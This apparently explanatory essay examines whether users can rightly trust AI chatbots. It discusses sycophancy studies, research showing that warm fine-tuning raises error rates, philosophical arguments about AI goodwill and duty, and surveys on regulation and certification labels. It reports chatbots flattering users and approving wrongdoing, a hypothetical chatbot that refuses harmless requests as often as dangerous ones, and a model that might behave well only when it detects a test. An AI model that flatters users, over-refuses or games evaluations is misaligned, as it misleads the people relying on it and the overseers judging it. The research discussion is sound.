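In the first experiment, Cheng and colleagues also varied whether the reply was friendly and human-like or neutral and machine-like. Style had no detectable effect of its own on trust. When the chatbot took the participant's side, moral trust rose less if the style was friendly, but this result was barely significant. Participants therefore responded much more to whether the chatbot took their side than to how friendly it was.

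The experiments had no neutral chatbot, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference in trust may therefore reflect dislike of criticism. Nobody had independently judged the real conflicts in the third experiment, so some participants may have been in the right. The imagined disputes are better evidence, if we accept the forum's verdicts. In those disputes, participants trusted the worse advice more.

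Real chatbots often give advice of this kind. Cheng and colleagues gave 11 leading models 2,000 posts from the same forum, all by people whom the forum's members had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models approved of the poster's actions in 51 percent of cases.

A chatbot's agreement is weak evidence if it would probably have agreed anyway. Suppose the woman thinks there is a 70 percent chance that the painkiller is safe, and tells the chatbot she expects it is. The table uses invented figures to compare an honest chatbot with a sycophantic one.

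| | Honest chatbot | Sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Says yes if the painkiller is safe | 95% | 98% |
| Says yes if it isn't | 10% | 40% |
| Chance that it is safe, after a yes | 96% | 85% |
| Chance that it is safe, after a no | 11% | 7% |

If she needs to be 90 percent sure, she can act on a yes from the honest chatbot but not from the sycophantic one. A no from the sycophantic chatbot is slightly stronger evidence than a no from the honest one, because it rarely contradicts her when she is right. She could avoid much of the problem by not saying what she expects.

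### Do warm models make more mistakes?

A chatbot can be kind and still contradict its user, so warmth has to be tested separately from sycophancy. To do this, Ibrahim and colleagues trained five language models, including GPT-4o, to write more warmly. They took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 replies in a warmer style, with instructions to keep the meaning and facts the same. They then trained the models on the rewritten replies. Human raters judged the new models warmer than the originals.

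The researchers then gave the original and warm models questions with known answers, covering trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models got between 4 and 35 percent wrong, depending on the task. The warm models' error rates were higher by 8.6 percentage points on the medical questions, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia.

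For some questions, the researchers also added a sentence in which the user expressed a feeling, described her relationship with the chatbot, or stated a wrong answer she believed.

| What the user added to the question | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| An emotion of any kind | 8.9 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| Admiration for the model, or deference to it | 5.2 |
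| A wrong belief | 11.0 |
| A wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

These estimates come from several different analyses, so small differences between them don't mean much. The range in the abstract, 10 to 30 points, is well above most of these averages and presumably describes the worst combinations of model and question. Still, the woman with the bad back is in one of the worse groups, because she is miserable and hopes to hear that the painkiller is safe.

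The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. They also refused harmful requests about as often. A buyer who looked only at benchmark scores would have missed the increase in errors. Warm models wrote shorter answers, but after the researchers allowed for length, the average increase in errors was still 7.0 points.

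### Was warmth the cause?

Any further training can make a model less accurate, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold style, meaning direct, concise and unemotional. The cold models did about as well as the originals or better, with error rates between 3 points higher and 13 points lower. Instructing models to be warm, without any training, also tended to increase errors, though by less and not as consistently. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warmth itself probably caused most of the increase in errors.

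*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) disputes this. It finds, from comparisons that hold the training data fixed, that much of the accuracy lost after training on conversations from this collection comes from *distribution shift* rather than the warm rewriting. Distribution shift here means that the conversations differ from the model's original training material, so learning from them can make the model worse at what it already does well.

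The two results may be compatible. Cold rewriting removes warmth but also makes replies more direct, which might improve accuracy. Suppose training on the conversations adds 5 points of error whatever the style, warm rewriting adds another 2.4, and cold rewriting removes 5. The warm models would then be 7.4 points worse than the originals and the cold ones no worse, much as Ibrahim and colleagues found, but warmth would account for only about a third of the warm models' added error. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that their warm and cold replies may have differed in ways other than warmth. The best comparison would be with models trained on the same replies without rewriting.

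*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat* finds that the effect of warmth depends on the task, the model and the method. It reports that models made more empathetic through reinforcement learning recalled facts less well and were less honest about beliefs.

### Can a chatbot be both warm and accurate?

There is no obvious reason why sympathy for someone's bad back should make the rest of an answer wrong. Good doctors are both kind and accurate. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training models on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as the replies of skilled therapists, though they say it is still unknown whether this would work.

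The study's training data may have made the conflict between warmth and reliability worse than it needs to be. The 2025 preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, includes the instructions for the warm rewriting, which called for empathy and an informal style, but also for reassurance, encouragement and validation of the user's feelings. Reassuring the woman about her painkiller is dangerous if it isn't safe. A model that learns to reassure people in every conversation may well reassure them about things that should worry them. A chatbot could express sympathy for her pain without reassuring her about the tablet, and nobody has shown that this alone would make it less accurate.

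Some results from 2026 suggest that better methods help. In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat*, models that adapted their tone to the task were more honest and less sycophantic than models trained simply to be warm, though their gains in empathy were less consistent. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on 390 conversations that invited sycophancy and 110 in which the user deserved some validation. The models were often sycophantic but rarely cold. An instruction to put accuracy first reduced sycophancy in all eight, but it also made most of them more likely to withhold validation from users who deserved it. In a smaller test with a prompt that expressly allowed warmth, this still happened with two of four assistants. So it seems hard to remove sycophancy by instruction alone without losing some appropriate kindness, though it may be possible with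 some models.

Warmth could also make answers better. People who feel at ease may mention something the chatbot needs to take into account, such as kidney trouble or how much they drink. Suppose one user in five has a condition that affects the right answer, a warm chatbot gets an extra 30 percent of these users to mention it, and having this information makes the chatbot right 45 percentage points more often. Overall accuracy would rise by 0.2 × 0.3 × 45, or 2.7 points. That would outweigh a 2.4-point loss from warmth, but not a 7.4-point loss.

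These figures are invented, and the experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues couldn't have detected this kind of benefit because each question already contained the information needed to answer it. To detect it, researchers would have to let patients describe their own problems to a warm or a neutral chatbot and then have doctors check the advice. What users disclose also matters. A user who mentions her kidneys gives the chatbot useful information, but mentioning only her sadness may make a warm model more likely to make mistakes.

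### How valid is warmth as a cue?

The experiments show how a model changes when researchers make it warmer, but a user choosing between chatbots needs to know whether the warmer products on the market tend to be less accurate. If accuracy varies a lot between products for other reasons, the effect of warmth will be hard to see.

Suppose half of all chatbots are warm, and within each half, error rates vary with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If warmth raises the error rate by 7.4 points, its correlation with accuracy across all the chatbots is about −0.35. If it raises the error rate by only 2.4 points, the correlation is about −0.12. Differences in funding, as in the earlier lens-model example, could raise the correlation to zero or above. No study described here has measured this correlation across real products.

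How warmth relates to reliability therefore depends on how developers produce it. Warmth probably goes with lower reliability in chatbots whose developers trained them on indiscriminately warm replies or rewarded them for pleasing users, although the size of the effect is in dispute. It may be almost unrelated to reliability in chatbots whose developers trained them to be kind and to disagree when they should. The woman can't see which method her chatbot's developers used, so she would do best to give its kind word no weight when she decides whether to take the painkiller.

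## Can an AI system have goodwill towards its user, or obligations?

The woman with the bad back could give the chatbot's kind word more weight if it came from real concern. A friend who cares about her has a reason to be careful about what he lets her take, and so does a pharmacist who recognises a duty to her. Philosophers disagree about whether an AI system could have goodwill or duties. Most users have probably never considered the question, but many judge AI systems in moral terms anyway.

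### Do people judge AI systems morally?

For Everett and colleagues, *moral trust* requires only that people see a system as ethical and sincere, so the system need not have any morals. For example, autonomous weapons could be more efficient than soldiers if they had better sensors, but people strongly distrust them, largely because they consider the weapons less moral.

The preprint that covered Google Maps and killer drones found that morality matters more for some systems than for others. Everett and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis in which performance predicted trust in chatbots and social robots less well than trust in automated vehicles and general algorithms. Moral judgements may explain some of this difference, but there are other possible explanations. For example, a passenger can see whether a car stays on the road, whereas a user often can't tell whether a chatbot's answer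 is right.

People also seem to distinguish goodwill from duty, much as Ryan does. In *Could Generative Language Models Have Moral Trustworthiness?*, Malle reports a study in which people sorted 41 words and phrases about trust into as many groups as they liked. They tended to group "kind" with "caring" and "principled" with "fair". Words for competence, dependability and honesty formed three more groups. Malle also reports that 70 percent of people regard robots and AI as suitable targets of blame. About 20 percent decline to judge a robot's moral trustworthiness, and people decline more often when the robot is simple.

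Yet people don't think these systems feel much. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), 975 participants rated 26 entities. On average, they rated ChatGPT about as capable of pleasure and pain as a rock, and they placed AI systems between inanimate objects and ants for the ability to plan and act. It seems odd to blame something, or call it benevolent, if you think it feels about as much as a rock. Perhaps people use "benevolent" for a system that behaves considerately, or for one whose makers meant well. If so, many users who trust a chatbot morally have no false beliefs about its inner life.

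Some trust in an AI's morals may really be an impression of its ability. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett found across nine studies with 3,895 people that people expected a more intelligent AI to be more moral. Myers and Everett consider this a misconception, because a system can become more intelligent without behaving better. Self-interest also affects these judgements. Everett and colleagues cite research in which people were less likely to see an AI's unfair decision as unjust when they gained from it.

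Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Not warm or cold, but appropriate*, studied a chatbot that gives moral advice, in an experiment described by Dolan (2026) in *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence*. Each of 447 people in China had a 20-turn conversation about stress with a chatbot that was either warm and used emojis or formal and efficient. They then read a moral dilemma that was either life-and-death or less serious. The chatbot recommended either accepting a smaller harm to prevent a larger one or refusing to cause harm whatever the consequences. Participants rated the chatbot's *moral agency* (whether it makes deliberate choices and can answer for them), its *moral emotion* (whether it feels or expresses concern) and its trustworthiness.

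The chatbot's style alone had little effect on how much agency or emotion people perceived in it. When the stakes were low, people tended to think the warm chatbot more capable of moral emotion and more trustworthy. When lives were at stake, they attributed more agency and emotion to the formal one, particularly if it recommended sacrificing one person to save several. They also attributed slightly more emotion to a chatbot that would make this sacrifice. Zhang suggests that they took this as concern for the people it would save.

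All of these chatbots ran on the same custom program, and the researchers had written their advice in advance. There is no reason to think that any of them cared more than another, so the differences in perceived concern can't have reflected real ones. They could still have been useful for predicting behavior, since a chatbot that refuses to trade one harm against another may well refuse again. The experiment couldn't show whether people predict such behavior correctly, because each participant saw only one recommendation.

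### Ryan's argument

Ryan thinks it is a mistake to treat an AI system as something we can place moral trust in. His argument has seven steps.

1. On the affective account, a trustworthy party acts from goodwill towards the truster and is moved by the thought that she is counting on it.
2. Only something with conscious feelings can be moved in this way, and AI has none.
3. On the normative account, the trusted party must be able to understand what the truster expects, choose whether to do it, and take the blame if it fails.
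4. AI can't be morally responsible for what it does.
5. So AI meets the conditions of the rational account only.
6. The rational account describes reliance, not trust.
7. So people can rely on AI, but AI isn't the kind of thing they can trust.

Ryan supports step 2 by arguing that nothing matters to a system that can't feel. Developers may program it to imitate emotional reactions, but he regards these as pre-defined responses with no feeling behind them. "Pre-defined" doesn't describe a modern chatbot's replies very well, since developers train it on examples and don't write the replies themselves. But a learned reply can also lack feeling, so Ryan's conclusion may still be right. Whether it is depends on what consciousness requires, which he doesn't try to settle.

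For step 4, Ryan considers an argument by Andreas Matthias that some machines learn and act so independently that nobody has enough control to be responsible for them. Ryan replies that somebody must answer for the harm. If a self-driving car crashes because of a fault in its software, he thinks it would be absurd for the manufacturer to disclaim responsibility by saying that the car made its own decisions. That seems right, but it doesn't prove that the car is blameless, since an employer and an employee can both be to blame for the same accident. Step 3 does exclude the car, because the car can't understand what its passengers expect of it or decide whether they are entitled to expect it.

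The argument also doesn't quite fit Ryan's definition of trust, which requires the truster to *think* that the other party acts from goodwill or commitment. A user who wrongly thinks this about her chatbot meets that condition. Ryan partly allows for this when he writes that if AI can't be trusted, any trust people place in it is misplaced. The most plausible reading of step 7 is therefore that people can trust AI on affective or normative grounds but are always wrong to do so.

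### Betrayal and the frightened employer

Step 6 rests largely on the difference between betrayal and disappointment. A friend who gets drunk and reveals a secret has betrayed the person who told him, but a dog that tears up the sofa has only disappointed its owner. According to Ryan, if feeling betrayed would never be an appropriate reaction to something's failure, then people were only relying on it rather than trusting it.

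He applies the test to a story by Herman Tavani about a self-driving car with a robot chauffeur called Johnny-Bot. Tavani has to get his wife to hospital and orders the robot to drive through a red light. It refuses because its job is to protect its passengers, and it resists when he tries to take control. Tavani feels let down but thinks it would be unfair to accuse the robot of betrayal, because its program doesn't leave it free to do anything else.

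This reason is doubtful, because a person's upbringing and character may also make it certain what she will do, and many philosophers would still blame her for it. A better reason would be that Johnny-Bot doesn't understand why the wife's life matters, though that is open to challenge if a machine can discuss the emergency sensibly, as a chatbot could.

Malle's figure of 70 percent doesn't refute Ryan, because the test is which reactions are appropriate, and people may blame machines inappropriately. The figure somewhat supports his worry that talk of trustworthy AI diverts responsibility from the people behind it. Everett and colleagues cite an experiment with a simulated drone strike, in which participants felt less responsible for their decisions when an AI had assisted them. But those participants were users, and the experiment didn't show that anyone excused the developers.

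Ryan's other main support for step 6 is Potter's example of a sexist employer who treats his female employees well only because he fears legal sanctions. Ryan argues that if the women know this, he can disappoint them but can't betray them, because they never trusted him. On the rational account, their reliance on him would still count as trust.

The employer has two separate faults. He doesn't respect these women, and his good behaviour would probably end if the law changed or he thought nobody would find out. If the sanctions were certain to last and he could never evade them, his staff could rely on him completely, but they would still have reason to resent his attitude. Someone who asks a chatbot whether a painkiller is safe cares mainly about the second fault, because she needs to know what keeps its answers accurate and whether that will still work when circumstances change. A model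 that behaved well only when it detected a test, a possibility METR took seriously with GPT-5.6 Sol, would have the second fault even if it had no attitude towards women.

Ryan also borrows two arguments from Onora O'Neill for distinguishing trust from reliance. The difference is real, but her arguments do little to establish it. She points out that people sometimes trust those with a poor record, as when former enemies sign a peace treaty, so trust can't just be a judgement of reliability. But the enemies may sign because the alternative is worse, or because both sides now have more to lose by fighting. She also argues that competent people with the same evidence should agree about how reliable someone is, but needn't agree about whether to trust him. In practice they may disagree about reliability too, if they began with different expectations.

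### Is it enough that a machine seems like someone?

According to Ryan, Mark Coeckelbergh accepts that machines don't meet the usual conditions for trust, but says that a machine can appear to its user as a kind of other person, and that the user may then have "quasi-trust" or "virtual trust" in it. Ryan thinks this trust is misplaced, misleads people about what AI can do, and makes it harder to see who is responsible.

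Coeckelbergh and Ryan may both be right, because Coeckelbergh describes an attitude that people have and Ryan denies that machines deserve it. Quasi-trust describes the woman's attitude quite well if the chatbot seems to her like a kindly nurse. But quasi-trust depends on how the chatbot appears, so she would quasi-trust another one with the same manner and twice the error rate just as much. Coeckelbergh's account therefore can't show that her trust is warranted.

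### Trusting people and machines together

Jeff Buechner and Tavani suggest that people can trust a whole network of people and machines. They start from Margaret Urban Walker's observation that much trust is habitual and isn't directed at any particular person. Someone walking through a city trusts strangers to follow the local customs and hardly thinks about it. Similarly, someone bidding on eBay trusts an arrangement that includes developers, support staff and software. Buechner and Tavani also use Walker's example of an airline passenger who gets bad service and resents the airline rather than any particular employee.

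Ryan thinks the airline example counts against them. If the passenger is right to resent the airline and not its individual staff, there is even less reason to resent the airline's software. He would say that eBay's users trust the company and rely on its website.

He seems right about who deserves the blame, but a network can be more reliable than the machine inside it. Suppose a hospital's chatbot gets 10 percent of its answers wrong, and a pharmacist reads every answer before it goes out and catches four mistakes in five. Only 2 percent of the answers patients receive are wrong, so a patient should trust this service more than the chatbot alone. But if the hospital later lets the chatbot answer alone and she doesn't know the pharmacist has gone, she will trust it too much. So she needs to know what she is trusting, even if she never settles whether a machine can be part of what she trusts.

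### Obligations that come from a purpose

An AI system might have obligations in the same sense that a smoke alarm ought to go off when there is a fire. When people say that an alarm ought to go off, they mean that this is what it is for, not that it has a conscience.

*Making Trust Safe for AI?* (Viehoff, 2023) summarises Philip Nickel's account of trust in medical AI, which uses an idea of this sort. In that account, a doctor trusts a diagnostic system when she gives it discretion over something valuable and expects it to serve its purpose, meaning that she thinks it ought to. If it fails, she blames its designers. Nickel thus holds the system to a standard but places the blame on people, whereas Ryan's normative account keeps the standard and the blame together.

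This is a sensible way to describe a faulty diagnostic system, and it makes no claim about the system's feelings. But something can have a purpose and still fail to fulfil it. A smoke alarm with a flat battery ought to go off in a fire, but it won't. A standard helps people recognise when a system has failed, but they need other evidence to predict whether it will.

It can also be unclear what a system is for. Users of the holiday-booking assistant imagined by Manzini and colleagues think its purpose is to find them good holidays, but its makers built it to earn payments from airlines and hotels. If the makers' intentions determine its purpose, then it does what it ought to do when it recommends a hotel that pays them but is wrong for the user. The user can take comfort from the assistant's purpose only if she knows what its makers wanted, which requires evidence about them.

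### Should we change what "trust" means?

Viehoff treats the dispute as a problem of conceptual engineering, which means deliberately choosing which concept to use for a given purpose. Several philosophers have proposed concepts of trust that don't depend on the trusted party's mental states. Andrea Ferrario and colleagues say a person has "simple trust" in a system when she is willing to rely on it without collecting further information about what it can do. C. Thi Nguyen defines trust as relying on something with an "unquestioning attitude", as people rely on a rope or the ground beneath their feet.

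These concepts conflict with the older ones. In Baier's well-known example, the people of Königsberg rely on the philosopher Immanuel Kant to take his walk at the same time every day. Baier says they don't trust him, because he isn't walking for their benefit. On Nguyen's account, they do trust him once they stop wondering whether he will appear.

Viehoff argues that it wouldn't matter which concept of trust people used if they all used the same one and knew what they were doing. In reality they don't, but he still thinks the main arguments against speaking of trust in machines are indecisive. He also sees a drawback in the narrower concept, since if machines can't be objects of trust, they can't be objects of distrust either. Durán and Pozzi (2025) cite Katherine Hawley in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* to point out that distrust involves a moral criticism that a mere lack of trust doesn't.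 For example, a patient neither trusts nor distrusts her doctor to repair her car.

The holiday-booking assistant shows why someone might want to keep the word "distrust". Calling the assistant unreliable seems inadequate when it reliably makes money for its owners. Ryan could answer that it is unreliable for the user's purposes and that she should direct her distrust at the makers. This answer works if the makers planned the behaviour, but it works less well if a chatbot has learned to flatter its users without anyone intending it, because the chatbot then works against their interests without anyone's ill will. "Unreliable" may still be accurate, but it doesn't convey that the chatbot's mistakes all lean towards what the user finds most pleasant.

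The newer concepts have a serious disadvantage of their own for anyone who wants trust to follow trustworthiness. If the woman trusts the chatbot in Ferrario's or Nguyen's sense, she has stopped looking for evidence about it. That may be reasonable with a rope she has inspected, but it is riskier with a chatbot, because its owner can replace it overnight and she could go on trusting it long after it had become worse.

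### A separate kind of trust for AI

Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023), in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, prefer to keep two concepts of trustworthiness, one for people and one for AI. They are responding to an objection they call "conceptual nonsense", after a remark by Thomas Metzinger, a member of the European Commission's expert group who thought that only humans could be trustworthy. They accept that AI systems have no motives, goodwill or moral obligations, but they think the phrase "trustworthy AI" is useful because it covers things that "reliable AI" leaves out.

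Zanotti and colleagues' main example is software that detects skin cancer from photographs. It may match or beat doctors in testing and still do worse on dark skin because the training data contained too few examples of it. It may also give no reasons for its diagnosis, which makes it hard to decide who is responsible for a mistake. They therefore want trustworthy AI to be fair, reasonably transparent, respectful of users' autonomy and subject to human oversight, as well as accurate. These qualities play the role that goodwill or duty plays in trust between people.

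Some of these requirements, such as fairness to patients with dark skin, are largely a matter of reliability. Others matter even if every diagnosis is correct, since a patient may reasonably want to know why she is having an operation and to have a person make the final decision. In principle, somebody could check whether a system meets each requirement, so trust based on them could match how trustworthy the system is. This makes the proposal more useful than quasi-trust.

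Zanotti and colleagues also think these qualities give users a kind of guarantee, as moral obligation does between people. They imagine climbing an old ladder while a colleague, Jessie, holds it. Jessie might get distracted, but is obliged not to let the climber fall on purpose, which makes the risk more acceptable. The comparison is imperfect. Jessie's obligation protects the climber because Jessie knows about it and will probably act on it. A requirement of fairness doesn't affect a chatbot unless developers have managed to build it in, so the user's assurance still depends on how well they did that.

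### Chatbots that state values and refuse requests

Ryan limits his argument to *narrow AI*, which he defines as systems for specific or limited tasks. He does so because the European expert group was concerned with such systems and because he regarded general AI as speculative. Software that examines photographs for skin cancer fits the definition easily, but the woman's chatbot doesn't, since it can discuss her medicines, her mood and her tax return in one conversation. It may also say that it values honesty and refuse to do things it describes as wrong.

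Refusal is important in Ryan's own account of normative trust. He imagines promising to keep a friend's secret, then learning that the friend is holding a politician captive in his basement. In Ryan's view, a trustworthy person must be able to see that this is a good reason to break the promise. A chatbot that refused to help hide the politician would at least behave as he thinks a moral agent should.

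Malle suggests that to be morally trustworthy, language models would have to represent the norms of different communities and situations, update them in response to feedback, and monitor and explain themselves truthfully. He also lists social manners, empathy and the ability to take another person's perspective. He leaves open whether language models can do all this. Researchers could test for most of these abilities without settling whether a model is conscious, so step 2 of Ryan's argument wouldn't stop them from finding that one chatbot was better than another in these respects.

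A chatbot can also give reasons for its answers. Malle reports that justifications affect people's trust in both humans and robots, even when people disagree with the moral decision. If the reasons describe what actually determined the answer, the user can use them to predict what the chatbot will do in similar cases. A plausible justification merely produced afterwards may make her more confident without improving her predictions.

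Refusals can be better evidence of a chatbot's carefulness than stated values. Suppose the woman thinks a chatbot is equally likely to be careful or careless about medicines. A careful one refuses to approve 90 percent of dangerous combinations and approves 90 percent of safe ones. A careless one refuses half of all combinations, dangerous or not. Both kinds nearly always say they care about her safety. The figures are invented, and the third row assumes the two answers are independent.

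| What the chatbot does | Probability if careful | Probability if careless | Chance that it is careful, given this behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that it cares about her safety | 95% | 95% | 50% |
| Refuses to approve a dangerous combination | 90% | 50% | 64% |
| Refuses to approve a dangerous combination and approves a safe one | 81% | 25% | 76% |

The statement is worthless as evidence here because both kinds of chatbot make it equally often. One refusal is modest evidence, since a chatbot that refuses too much will also refuse when it should. The pair of answers is stronger evidence because it shows some ability to tell dangerous combinations from safe ones, though she needs a leaflet or a pharmacist to know which combinations are dangerous.

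A stated value can still be useful if it is specific. If a chatbot says it will always mention when it is unsure, the user can check whether it does. If it then gives a wrong answer without any warning, she learns that both the answer and the statement were unreliable.

Conversation does less to make a chatbot an appropriate target of blame. It can apologise for a mistake, but it has no licence to lose and can't pay compensation. A pharmacist who apologises will probably remember the mistake and take more care with the next customer, whereas a chatbot may apologise and then give the next user the same wrong answer unless somebody changes the system. It may be more like a moral agent than Johnny-Bot is, but a harmed user still has to take her complaint to a person or an organisation.

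### What can a belief in goodwill predict?

If Ryan is right, every chatbot lacks goodwill, so goodwill can't explain why some chatbots are more reliable than others. Most doctors, by contrast, have medical training and accept duties towards their patients, so a patient who relies on this is usually right. She can still be badly wrong, as Durán and Pozzi illustrate with Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for over 20 years without any medical qualification. But on Ryan's view, a user who believes that her chatbot cares about her is always wrong.

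Her belief that the chatbot cares may still depend on how it behaves. Perhaps she thinks it cares because it asked whether she had kidney trouble, and a chatbot that asks relevant questions is more likely to give the right answer. A sailor who thinks a red evening sky is a god's promise of fine weather may forecast as well as one who has noticed that the two go together. The woman's trust could likewise rise and fall with the quality of the chatbot's questions, and her false belief would do no harm as long as it depended on them.

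The harm comes when she relies on the belief in new situations. A friend's goodwill supports predictions well beyond what he has already done. If he has always been careful about her medicines because he cares about her, he will probably also be careful about her money, or admit that he knows nothing about it. A chatbot's good record on medicines gives much less support to such a prediction. Suppose it is right 95 percent of the time about common painkillers but only 70 percent of the time about rare interactions. With the same stakes as before, a gain of 1 against a loss of 9, its advice about common painkillers is worth acting on, but following its advice about rare interactions loses her 2 on average. If she went by its record, she would have some reason to rely on it only for the questions she had checked, whereas if she thought it cared about her, she would expect it to warn her when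 its advice was unreliable.

Even if Ryan is wrong and some system does have goodwill, users would need a way to tell it apart from systems that don't. A kind manner or a statement that it cares isn't enough, because developers can train a system without goodwill to produce either. Researchers might find better signs inside the system, but the woman couldn't see those while using it.

The same reasoning applies to duties. If the chatbot can't recognise or accept a duty, her belief that it owes her a correct answer gives her no reason to expect one. But the hospital whose name appears on the app has duties to its patients and employs people who know about them. Her belief that the hospital owes her a correct answer can therefore be true, and it is evidence about the chatbot to the extent that those people have checked the chatbot.

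## Do laws, audits and company promises give good grounds for trust?

A company trained the model that answers the woman with the bad back, the hospital put its name on the app, and governments set rules for both. Unlike the chatbot, these organisations can clearly have duties. But organisations do neglect their duties, so she needs to know when expecting them to fulfil those duties is a good guide to the chatbot's answers.

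### When do people think about the maker?

Someone using a chatbot may not think about its makers at all. INSEAD Knowledge's *Could More Human-Like AI Undermine Trust?* summarises a theory, developed by researchers at the business school INSEAD, that this depends on how much *agency* a system seems to have, meaning how far it appears to think, plan and act. If it seems to have little, people's trust depends mostly on how trustworthy they think its designer is. If it seems to have a lot, they judge the system itself, because they hold it responsible for what it does.

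The theory also predicts that apparent agency can both raise and lower trust, so making a chatbot more human-like could have either effect overall. A system that seems to act for itself looks more capable, which raises trust. But people dislike the prospect of betrayal, and a failure feels more like betrayal if the system seems to have had a choice. *Artificial Intelligence, Trust, and Perceptions of Agency*, the academic article behind the summary, presents these ideas as propositions and doesn't test them.

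If the theory is right, lifelike chatbots draw users' attention away from developers without reducing the developers' control over them. The woman might judge the chatbot by its conversation and never ask who can change it.

Some experiments suggest that people are more discerning than this. *Relationship Between Trust in the Artificial Intelligence Creator and Trust* (Saffarizadeh, Keil and Maruping, 2024) reports four randomised experiments on whether trust in a system's creator carries over to the system. Trust carried over more when the creator could steer the system, and less when the user could steer it or the system was autonomous. That is sensible, because a creator's good intentions matter more if the creator decides what the system does. If the hospital can correct the chatbot's answers, the woman's opinion of the hospital should count for more than if the hospital only lends the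 chatbot its name.

The two lines of work are compatible, but combining them carries a danger. A user may think a chatbot's independent manner means that nobody is steering it, when its developer chose that manner.

### Confidence in laws that few people know

The largest survey on the subject suggests that beliefs about institutions matter a great deal. In *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, a study by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) questioned more than 48,000 people in 47 countries and estimated how strongly four groups of beliefs predicted trust in AI systems. Larger numbers in the table mean a stronger association.

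| What people believe | Association with trust in AI |
|---|---|
| Laws and safeguards are adequate, and organisations will use AI in the public interest | 0.62 |
| AI will bring benefits | 0.23 |
| They understand AI and can use it (including any training they have had) | 0.11 |
| AI carries risks | −0.08 |

Gillespie and colleagues call institutional factors the strongest drivers of trust. But they measured everything in one survey, so the influence could run the other way. Someone who already likes AI may assume that the law has it under control. They also didn't measure whether AI had given people correct answers, so we can't tell how the effect of confidence in institutions compares with that of a good track record. The top row also combines two beliefs, that companies will behave well and that the law can make them. A person may hold the first because she doubts the second, trusting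 a company to behave well because she thinks the law is too weak to force it to.

Most of the people who thought the law adequate probably knew little about it. In the same survey, 83 percent were not aware of any law, regulation or government policy on AI in their country, but an average of 43 percent agreed with statements that regulation and safeguards were adequate. Even if everyone who knew of a law thought it adequate, at least 26 percent of respondents would still have been satisfied without knowing of any. They may have had general laws in mind, such as consumer protection, or trusted their government to have dealt with the matter. Both could be reasonable grounds for trust, but they don't depend on what the rules for AI require.

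Comparisons between countries also suggest that public confidence in AI rules is a poor guide to how strict those rules are. The European Union had already adopted its AI Act, the most comprehensive law of its kind, yet no more than a third of people in Germany, France, Ireland, Sweden or Finland thought the rules were adequate, compared with 73 percent in India. Europeans may expect more of regulation, and most of the Act did not yet apply.

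People's confidence also depends on the organisation. In the richer countries, 78 percent had at least moderate confidence in universities and healthcare institutions to develop and use AI in the public interest, compared with 64 percent for big technology companies. A hospital's name on an app is therefore likely to reassure more people than the name of the company that built the model, even if the hospital only paid for the app.

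When Gillespie and colleagues asked what would make people more willing to trust an AI system, 84 percent chose monitoring of its accuracy and 82 percent chose clarity about who is accountable. Assurance by an independent third party came last of eight options, at 74 percent. That ranking seems backwards, because a company's promise to monitor accuracy gives much better grounds for trust if someone outside the company can confirm that the monitoring happens.

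### What do certification labels do to trust?

A certification label is supposed to spare users from checking an AI system themselves. An auditor checks it, and the label shows the result in a form that anyone can read. *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) tested one such label with 302 people in Switzerland. Each participant chose one low-stakes use of AI, such as planning a route, and one high-stakes use, such as medical diagnosis. They rated their trust in each from 0 to 100, learned about the label, and then rated the same systems again, assuming each had been awarded the label.

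With the label, trust in the high-stakes systems rose from 49.4 to 58.5, and trust in the low-stakes ones rose from 66.7 to 73.3. Willingness to use them rose by 8.4 and 4.6 points respectively. The label therefore had a larger effect where mistakes would be more serious, but on average people still trusted labelled high-stakes systems less than unlabelled low-stakes ones.

These figures probably overstate the effect a label would have on a real product, where people may not notice it in the corner of an app. Participants had just read about the label and could easily guess why the researchers were asking the same questions again, and no group rated the systems twice without it.

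The bigger problem is what the label certified. A Swiss foundation developed it, as the Digital Trust Label, for digital services in general. Its 35 criteria cover security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users. As an example of reliability, Scharowski and colleagues say the provider must keep the service running, which doesn't ensure that the woman gets correct answers. A chatbot could have well-encrypted data and almost no interruptions, and still be wrong about her painkiller.

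In interviews with 12 people before the survey, one wanted a criterion for how often the AI had been right, and some worried that a label without accuracy figures could lead to "blind trust". In the survey, 214 people said they would be more likely to accept a labelled AI's decision, but only 167 agreed that the label addressed their concerns. So at least 47 people said the label would make them more likely to accept an AI's decision without agreeing that it addressed their concerns.

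*In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally made no difference to people's trust in an AI system, but that people trusted the system more if they trusted the institution that issued the seal. Participants most wanted seals that verify the system, but understood this kind least. Interviewees in *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) often wanted a central body to issue labels. This makes sense if a label is only as reliable as its issuer, but it means that users who can't judge a chatbot have to judge its certifier instead.

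None of these studies could show whether labels help people trust the right systems. The systems in the Swiss survey were imaginary, so none was better than another, but trust still went up. A better experiment would use real systems of known accuracy. One group would see labels that only the better systems had earned, and another would see the same labels assigned at random. The researchers would then check whether people in the second group learned to ignore the labels.

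### When is a duty good evidence?

Suppose a company promises to test every update of its medical chatbot, and could save €2 million a year by not bothering. If it skips the tests, it risks being found out and losing €50 million in fines and lost customers. A company that cared only about money would keep its promise if

chance of being found out × loss if found out > saving from skipping the tests.

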